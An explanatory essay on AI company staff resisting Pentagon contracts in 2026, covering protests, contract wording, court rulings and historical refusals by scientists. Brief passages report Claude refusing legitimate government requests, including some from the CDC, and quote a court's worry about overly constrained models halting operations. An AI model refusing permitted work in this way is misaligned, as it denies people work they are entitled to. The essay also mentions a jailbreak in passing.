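The cleared employees matter to the argument that staff can act as a restraint, because they may be among the few people who could see the Pentagon cross a red line. But their job also includes helping the military use the system. The contract document that The Intercept obtained provides for OpenAI engineers to do this, including at combatant commands. An engineer who discovered a forbidden use there could raise an objection with OpenAI, but might be prosecuted for telling anyone without a clearance.

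### The backlash and what it changed

Some OpenAI employees voiced their anger publicly within days. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, wrote on X that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety, asked for independent lawyers to examine the contract. (OpenAI dismissed Wang in October, in the separate dispute over sensitive information.) One employee told Gold that many colleagues respected Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon (*Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*). Many also accepted that the government needed AI to compete with China, and were annoyed mainly by how rushed the deal was. Some thought Anthropic was getting too much credit, given its years of work with the Pentagon and Palantir.

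Customers also protested by uninstalling ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store.

Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations, and by 2 March they had agreed on new wording, under which the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second clause extended the ban to tracking people with commercially acquired personal data, which closed the gap Jain had described. Altman also said intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

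The protest therefore produced a real improvement in three days. Anthropic had sought similar guarantees, and its insistence on stricter surveillance safeguards had helped end its talks with the Pentagon, according to an Atlantic report cited in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). A Pentagon official gave a different explanation of why OpenAI got the guarantees, telling Axios that the new language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" (*Scoop*, 2026). On this account, the Pentagon could accept limits from a company willing to talk, but not from one it accused of having "personal vendettas".

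The new surveillance clauses protect only Americans, and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could leave room for surveillance that officials describe as a by-product of something else. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, welcomed the surveillance wording as a significant improvement but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Nobody had formally signed the added wording when Axios reported it. OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement reflected its red lines, but the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in the released version of the company's February contract.

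Employee pressure doesn't fully explain the improved terms. OpenAI was also losing customers, and the Pentagon needed to keep its deal with OpenAI because it had just banned its best supplier. But employees did shape how Altman handled the problem. He first explained the new terms in a message to them, in which he called the original announcement "opportunistic and sloppy".

Altman was less accommodating about how the military would use the models. At a staff meeting on 3 March, he told employees that they might approve of one American military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* (2026) quotes the remark from a transcript that CNBC saw. Altman said publicly that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

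Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". TechCrunch's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits in response to Pentagon deal* quotes a follow-up in which she called this "a governance concern first and foremost", because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its safeguards.

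OpenAI replied that Kalinowski was neither a researcher nor the head of the robotics division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). This correction matters somewhat for bargaining power, because a manager of hardware operations is easier to replace than a leading researcher. Kalinowski also left after the contract changed, and no further change is known to have followed.

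### The court brief

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting its lawsuit. They called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power" (Business Today, *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government*, 2026). They also warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Zeff, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*, 2026).

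The best-known signer was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He and the others signed in a personal capacity. Google did not file a brief, but Microsoft did.

Far fewer people signed the brief than the open letter, but they used their standing as experts to argue, in a case against their own government, that a competitor's concerns were legitimate. By helping to get the designation struck down, they could also make refusing less risky for every AI company. Anthropic won in August, though it would be hard to show that the brief changed the outcome.

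### One indispensable executive

Google had not yet signed, and Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was trying to stop it from signing. Turner assumed that Google had learned how to withstand petitions, strikes and sit-ins, so he looked for someone it needed too much to lose, and chose Jeff Dean. Dean was Google's 30th employee and co-led development of its Gemini models. He had also spoken out against using AI for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

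Turner could also appeal to a promise. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, to neither take part in nor support developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Other signers included its head, Demis Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, and the senior Google researchers Raia Hadsell and Jay Yagnik. Hassabis has said that when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology.

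Google would have more to lose if ten top researchers threatened to leave than if one did, but Turner thought a group would be easier to break up. Google could offer some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and once a few had accepted, the rest would doubt that anyone would really leave. Turner therefore wanted one person to make the threat, with others supporting him.

In late February Turner and some friends gathered about 250 signatures from Google's AI staff on a petition to Dean. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that they wanted Google to adopt Anthropic's red lines: no surveillance of American citizens with Gemini, and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner later regretted asking for protection only for Americans. Several senior employees indicated privately that they would support Dean if he confronted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

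Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March, bringing a 25-page proposal that Google could put to the Pentagon as a counteroffer. Its contract terms would have barred targeting without human control and the profiling of people not under specific suspicion, while allowing uses such as missile defence. The proposal also included a seven-member review body, appointed by the chief scientist, to advise on contracts. The cloud division, which sells to the military, would hold two seats.

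The review body could not have vetoed a contract or delayed a deal by more than ten days, and its advice would have stayed private. But if Google's leaders had overruled it, all AI employees would have learned of it from a yearly report. The leaders could have abolished the body only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found. Turner had watched Google delete its weapons pledge in 2025 and wanted the people who could refuse to work on the results to know the next time Google backed away from a commitment.

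Dean did not take up the idea of leading such a body. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that less senior colleagues looked at it and seemed enthusiastic, but that the senior staff never answered.

Turner also asked for help from outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket". Turner says Russell agreed on stage to press for a statement by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose members would vote on it. The association held no vote and issued no statement. One of its officials gave Turner several reasons, including that Anthropic had already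 announced it would not give in.

Turner believes Dean could have stopped Google's deal by threatening to resign, and infers from the deal's lack of binding limits that Dean never made the threat. Turner admits this is a guess. Dean may have threatened to leave and failed to stop the deal, or concluded that a threat would not work. The year's events therefore do not show whether one indispensable executive can stop a government contract.

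Hassabis has defended a different way of influencing Google. He told his biographer that he once wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trusting anyone, but later decided to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a seat "at the table". He has also argued that Google must work with governments so that democratic values prevail in AI. Turner replied that Hassabis had held that seat throughout the negotiations and that the staff who objected had gained nothing binding from it. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, reached the same conclusion in his essay "Trust is not Governance".

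### Google signs

In late April more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to turn down all classified military work, a demand that went further than Anthropic's red lines. According to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, they warned that the military could use Gemini on a classified network for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without employees knowing. They reasoned that the only way to be sure of avoiding such uses was to stay off those networks.

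On 27 April news broke that Google had signed. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night and says Google never announced the contract to its staff. A week later the letter had about 1,000 signatures, but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues still had not heard of the letter or the deal.

| | OpenAI, with the March additions | Google |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose |
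| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps control | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

OpenAI's contract uses "shall not", which normally creates an obligation, so OpenAI could accuse the Pentagon of breaking the contract and end the agreement. Google's uses "should not", which expresses a wish, and experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock added that Google has to remove Gemini's safeguards if they block something lawful that the government wants to do.

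Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI at Cambridge, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. But OpenAI had published less of its contract, and Bullock warned that clauses elsewhere might undermine its assurances. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents released from Google's or xAI's agreements, but was still waiting for their classified contracts, which might contain one.

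Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would keep doing so. Google could also point out that other companies had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had faced severe consequences for refusing them. The DeepMind researcher doubted that today's models could run on a weapon such as a drone, because they are too large and too slow. The researcher was more concerned about the precedent, since it would be hard to restore limits once more capable models arrived.

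### The people who left

Turner left on 9 June because of the contract, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and did not join another AI company. René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android platform security, also resigned over the contract, saying "Management has lost its moral compass".

Dean left in August, after Pichai tried to keep him. Turner said Dean had honoured his 2018 pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon contract. Whatever his reason, he left more than three months after Google signed the contract, when the prospect of losing him could no longer affect the terms.

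Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who had taken part in the union effort, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. She stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. Liguori objected to Google's contracts with both the American and the Israeli militaries, but she also wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer believed the general-purpose AI the company was racing to build would do the world more good than harm. Better contract terms might therefore not have kept her.

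These people left one at a time over about five months. None of the departures was part of a joint threat made while Google was still negotiating, when such a threat could have had the most effect.

### What staff changed

Staff helped to change one contract, OpenAI's with the Pentagon. OpenAI would probably have kept its original wording if nobody had protested, and the revision added a specific ban on using purchased data. Customers and the Pentagon's need for a replacement supplier also contributed to the change.

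Google's staff may have delayed its contract with the Pentagon, but they gained no binding limits from any delay. Google signed two months after OpenAI, and Turner believes the court brief, with Dean's name on it, made the Pentagon hesitate by reminding officials of Project Maven. But classified contracts can take months to negotiate even without protest, and Google still signed ten weeks before Hegseth's deadline.

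Google also withdrew from bidding for a military drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. This is evidence that people with a formal role in approving projects can still stop one, as Google's privacy team did with Dragonfly. Reviewers could assess the drone project because they knew its purpose in advance, but a contract for any lawful use doesn't specify a particular use for them to assess.

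OpenAI's and Google's staff had similar complaints, so timing probably explains much of the difference in what they achieved. OpenAI announced its deal on the night the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, when the government had few alternatives. By late April, OpenAI and xAI had both agreed to supply classified networks, so the Pentagon could manage without Google. Google also kept quiet about its contract and faced no customer backlash.

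### Did Anthropic fear losing its staff?

Anthropic's leaders and staff wanted the same thing, so its refusal can't show that employees can make a reluctant company resist the government. The company may still have refused partly because it feared resignations, but no public evidence of this has emerged. In his statement, Amodei explained the refusal by citing democratic values and the unreliability of current models, and didn't mention staff.

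Amodei's silence about researchers quitting isn't strong evidence that he didn't fear it. A chief executive defying the Pentagon has good reason to talk about conscience rather than advertise that his researchers might leave. OpenAI would also have seemed like a place for them to go, since Altman was claiming the same red lines on the day Amodei refused.

Amodei says Anthropic lost several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is some evidence that its leaders will give up money for their beliefs. But the decision fitted Washington's own policy towards China, so it is weak evidence of how they would behave if the government opposed them.

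Conviction and fear of losing staff may also be hard to separate at a company like Anthropic. Researchers who join a company because of its red lines are more likely to leave if it abandons those lines, so leaders who hire such people make it harder for themselves to back down later. Amodei may have refused without thinking about resignations, but a successor tempted to accept the Pentagon's terms would have to consider them.

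## What can the US government compel, and may staff rightly resist?

Whether an AI company has more to fear from its government than from its staff depends partly on what the government can lawfully do to each. The US government can require a company to fill defence orders, shut it out of government work or stop it from supplying a model to foreigners. It has far less power over the company's employees, who in peacetime can nearly always quit.

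### Ordering a company to supply a model

In February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined what Hegseth could have demanded. He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I, the part of the Act that lets the president compel production.

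Title I lets the government require companies to fill government orders before any others. Agencies use this power regularly, and it wasn't at issue in the Anthropic dispute. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used these broader powers to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Their limits are largely untested.

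Rozenshtein thought the government's chances in court would depend on whether it wanted the existing model on new terms or a retrained one.

If the government wanted the existing Claude without the contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, its lawyers could argue that the product was the same and only the terms had changed. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the product and that it didn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The distinction matters because Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, though the department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought both arguments had weaknesses, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

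Retraining Claude to remove its refusals looks much more like making a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can order goods that a company does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has argued that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and did not. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is expression, and that forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects. The courts have not settled that question.

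The government therefore has a better legal case for demanding that a company delete a contract clause, which takes no help from researchers, than for demanding that it retrain a model, which requires skilled staff.

Anthropic's red lines for the military existed only as contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But changing the terms may not be enough to get a model to do a task that its training makes it decline. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix this.

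The government might get its way without winning in court. Disobeying an order under the Act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to halt the order. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The president's powers under the Act also expire unless Congress extends them, and the extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran through September 2026.

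### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws instead of issuing such an order. Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports only one known earlier public use of either law, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

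Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review designations under the 2018 Act. The two courts reached opposite results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the Northern District of California, struck down the section 3252 designation. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and explained why. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but it stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access models it had already delivered. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

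Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers had conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order.

The brief from AI company employees contributed a little to this result. Lin cited its argument that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. But she had plenty of other evidence, including Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

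On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas also raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations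 to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She argued that "manipulate" means deliberate, deceptive subversion because the law lists it with words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforced its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

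The judges disagreed partly because the two laws differ. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition. But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for what Anthropic had said, while the majority found that it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the government considered essential.

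In the majority's view, a company can criticise the Pentagon freely but can still face a designation for refusing its terms. That view offers little protection to a company that wants to keep a red line.

The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects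 the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for military work, but Judge Lin's ruling lifted the wider bans. Anthropic had estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Other companies now have more reason to fear a similar penalty, which makes them less likely to side with their staff.

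The D.C. Circuit's reasoning might also turn a believable staff threat, which gives researchers their bargaining power, into a reason to exclude their company. If a supplier is a risk because it might change its product to deny the military a function, officials could point to researchers who had publicly promised to refuse certain work. Neither court considered that situation.

Exclusion at least does not force staff to do the work. The designation cost Anthropic business, but it did not make anyone there build a surveillance tool.

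### Stopping a company from supplying a model

The government can also order a company to stop supplying a model, as it did with the June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Mike Masnick of Techdirt, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's staff had little to refuse, and resigning would not have restored access. Anyone who kept serving foreign customers without the required licence could have been prosecuted, and a wilful breach of export law carries up to 20 years in prison. Officials can therefore forbid someone from providing a service far more easily than they can make them build one.

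### What the government can require of a person

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court has held that it doesn't prevent conscription. Outside these exceptions, neither the government nor an employer can generally force an engineer to keep working. Someone who leaves in breach of contract may owe money, but American courts don't order employees to return to work.

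In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court explained why the right to quit matters. Florida had made it easy to convict workers of fraud if they took an advance on their wages and then left. The Court struck down the law, reasoning that workers' main defence against bad treatment is their freedom to change employers. AI researchers' bargaining power comes from the same freedom.

An order under the Defense Production Act would not take away employees' right to quit. The company would have to fill the order with the staff who were willing to stay.

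People who stay and resist have less protection. A court order against a company can also bind employees who know about it, so someone who secretly obstructs the work risks punishment for contempt. The company can usually dismiss someone who openly declines the task. Those who leave still have to keep classified information secret.

The government can also stop a strike more easily than it can stop individual resignations. Under a 1947 law, the president can ask a court to suspend a strike for up to 80 days if it affects a substantial part of an industry and endangers national health or safety. In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld such an order against striking steelworkers because the strike was delaying defence projects. A research strike across several frontier companies might conceivably meet the same test. But the law also provides that no individual has to work without consent, so researchers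 could still resign.

When Apple resisted the FBI in 2016, some of its engineers were reportedly ready to resign. The court could have penalised the company for disobeying, but it could not have stopped the engineers from leaving.

The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. Rozenshtein recounts that in a similar case in New York, a judge rejected the government's request, concluding that it sought an authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to compel companies. An AI company might therefore find it harder than Apple did to fight an order in court, although its engineers would have the same right to quit as Apple's.

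### Orders that staff don't know about

Apple's engineers could consider resigning because the order was public, but most of the people at Yahoo who might have objected didn't know their company had received one.

In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for information US intelligence officials wanted. Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's chief executive, and its top lawyer had asked email engineers to write the program without telling the security team. The security team discovered the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned after learning that Mayer had approved it, according to Reuters' sources.

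Yahoo called the report misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems. The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had been acting under a secret court order and had adapted a filter it already used to detect spam and child abuse images.

According to both newspaper accounts, a few engineers did the work, and the people most likely to refuse were not among them. The security team found out only after the software was running. Stamos resigned, but the public did not learn about the program for more than a year, so his departure put little pressure on Yahoo.

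An AI company could keep a similar project just as quiet. Many companies already run filters on what people type into their chatbots, and changing what a filter detects takes much less work than building one. Some employees would have to know about the change, but they might be the ones most comfortable with government work.

### How the government can manage without unwilling staff

Staff who do know about a project may still be unable to stop it, because the government may already have the model. The federal district court for the Northern District of California found that Claude does not change by itself once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and that Anthropic can't alter it or switch it off. If all of Anthropic's researchers had resigned in March 2026, the military's copy would still have worked the next day.

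Officials can also rely on a small team with security clearances, chosen partly because its members are willing to do the work, or go to another company. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

But a delivered model becomes outdated. Engineers have to train a new model to replace Claude because they can't update it like ordinary software. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", the majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

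The majority meant this as a reason for letting the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, since the company could change Claude's behaviour with each new version. It also supports the researchers' claim to bargaining power, because the military depends on people continuing to train models. How soon their absence would hurt the military depends on the task. An old model might soon be inadequate for defending networks against newer hacking tools, but it could keep sorting intercepted messages for years.

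| Government demand | Skilled work needed | Likely effect of staff refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using a delivered model | Little, mostly by the customer | Almost none |
| Remove limits from a contract | None | None, unless the model itself declines the task |
| Cut off foreign users | Very little | Almost none |
| Adapt an existing filter for surveillance | A few people for a short time | A delay, if those people refuse |
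| Retrain a model to refuse less | A small skilled team | A longer delay, unless the government has the weights and its own engineers |
| Supply each new generation of models | Many people, continuously | A serious loss, unless another company can replace it |

A government that expects resistance has reason to obtain a finished model and permissive contract terms before it asks for anything controversial. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause provides such terms. Researchers who wait for an objectionable request before they refuse may find that the government no longer needs their help to carry it out.

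### Should staff have this power?

Many people think researchers shouldn't hold up a government demand even where they could. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He and Trump argued that such decisions belong to the elected commander-in-chief, not to technology executives. The D.C. Circuit's majority likewise wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

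Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this creates uncertainty during operations (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation unlawful, agreed that the government had a real concern about reliability.

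This concern applies even more to staff. The Pentagon can negotiate with a company and hold it to a contract, but hundreds of researchers may each refuse different work. Voters can't remove them, and some aren't American citizens.

Defenders of refusal answer that declining to take part isn't a veto. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could stop buying from the company. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so.

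One part of the negotiations fits this defence less well. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. A commander who had to phone a supplier during an operation could reasonably call this a veto, though Anthropic may have meant it as a concession, since the alternative was no exception at all.

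The defence that refusal is mere abstention also assumes that someone else will do the work, so it is weakest when collective refusal is most effective. The government can go to a competitor if one company's staff refuse, but it may have no one else to turn to if the leading researchers at every frontier company refuse together. Their refusal would then have the effect of a veto, even though each of them had only declined a task.

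Defenders also argue, as Amodei did about surveillance, that the law has not kept up with the technology. An "any lawful use" clause lets officials decide on uses the law does not yet address, and the Pentagon writes much of the policy on autonomous weapons. When Congress has not addressed a use, deferring to the elected government, as critics want, means deferring to the executive branch alone.

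Still, a gap in the law doesn't show that researchers should fill it. They have special knowledge of whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, and officials would be unwise to ignore it. But researchers have no comparable expertise in how much privacy the public should give up for security.

Conscience is a different justification for refusing, because it doesn't depend on researchers knowing better than officials. American law already lets conscience limit what some employers can require. Prison staff and contractors, for example, can decline to take part in federal executions on moral or religious grounds. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who had quit after his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets.

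These protections excuse an individual but leave the employer free to find someone else. They support the right to abstain that DeepMind's staff have asked for, but they do less to justify organising a refusal so that nobody is left to do the work. The organisers of such a refusal are trying to change policy, and they need a reason that would persuade others, such as evidence that an order is illegal. Defenders can reply that strikes and boycotts are a normal part of democratic politics, and that people keep their right to quit when they act together.

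Open refusal is easier to defend than sabotage. Officials who know that researchers have refused can look for a replacement or ask Congress to act, but they can do neither if someone has secretly weakened the model. The government told Lin that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" Claude to reflect its own moral judgments. She found no basis for suspecting this, but she and Henderson thought Congress had written the supply chain laws to deal with hidden sabotage.

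Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than the Pentagon or the company. Rozenshtein considers the values built into military AI "too important to be resolved by a Cold War-era production statute". If Congress had set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten the company.

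Such rules would also change the case for staff refusal. If Congress banned a use, engineers who refused to work on it would be upholding the law. If Congress approved the use after an open debate, engineers could still quit for reasons of conscience, but they could no longer argue that Congress's inaction had forced them to act.

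## Does refusal survive a war?

In peacetime, an American researcher who objects to government work can nearly always quit. In wartime, the government has more reason to stop people from leaving and can ask Congress for new powers to do it. Researchers may also come to see work they once thought wrong as necessary when the country is in danger.

Few states have depended on specialists as scarce as today's leading AI researchers, so there are few past refusals to learn from. Some happened during total war, when a state turns its whole economy over to fighting, others during the cold war, and others during disputes in countries more or less at peace.

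### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave it on moral grounds. A few others had declined to join, including Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission and turned down a place on the British team, and the Italian physicist Franco Rasetti. Meitner lived in Sweden and Rasetti in Canada, and neither had a job on the project to lose.

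Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

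The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could easily disprove conversations it described, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. The order to keep silent may have protected the project more than the accusation did, because a resignation can encourage colleagues only if they know the reason for it.

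Rotblat talked to colleagues about why they had stayed. Many wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat considered these the scientists with a social conscience, and thought the majority were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

In 1945 the main objections came from the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In June a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it against Japan. Four senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against a demonstration, writing that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts.

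Leo Szilard, a Chicago physicist who had helped start the project, then asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them (*A Petition to the President of the United States*, 1945). Seventy people signed the petition's final version, including two members of an army unit that supplied technicians to the project.

None of them threatened to stop work, and it would have made little difference if they had. The project had tested a bomb the day before the petition's date, and the Chicago laboratory had already done its main part. Most of Szilard's colleagues also objected more to how the government might use the bomb than to using it at all. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, only three wanted to keep the bomb out of the war altogether.

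Truman never saw the petition. Groves insisted that it go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton, who sent it to Groves through Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Groves held it until August. When it reached the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, an assistant filed it as secret. At Oak Ridge, another project site, the army stopped people from collecting signatures on the grounds that the petition implied a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it.

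Groves later looked for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets, and found none. Officials also drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the text of the petition online, concludes that the lists were probably a tool for retaliation. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of the signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted to make such weapons.

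### Kapitsa and the Soviet bomb

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa is reputed to have refused to build a bomb for Stalin. Nikita Khrushchev, in an account printed in Time's *Special Section*, said Kapitsa would not do military research. In *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, Kozhevnikov (1991) examined Kapitsa's letters and found much less of a moral refusal.

Soviet officials stopped Kapitsa from returning to Cambridge, where he had worked for 13 years, after he visited home in 1934. The state built him an institute in Moscow, and during the war he ran a government department that made oxygen for the air force and for explosives. In 1945 he joined the committee in charge of the atomic bomb, under Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police. Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov were the only scientists among the committee's nine members.

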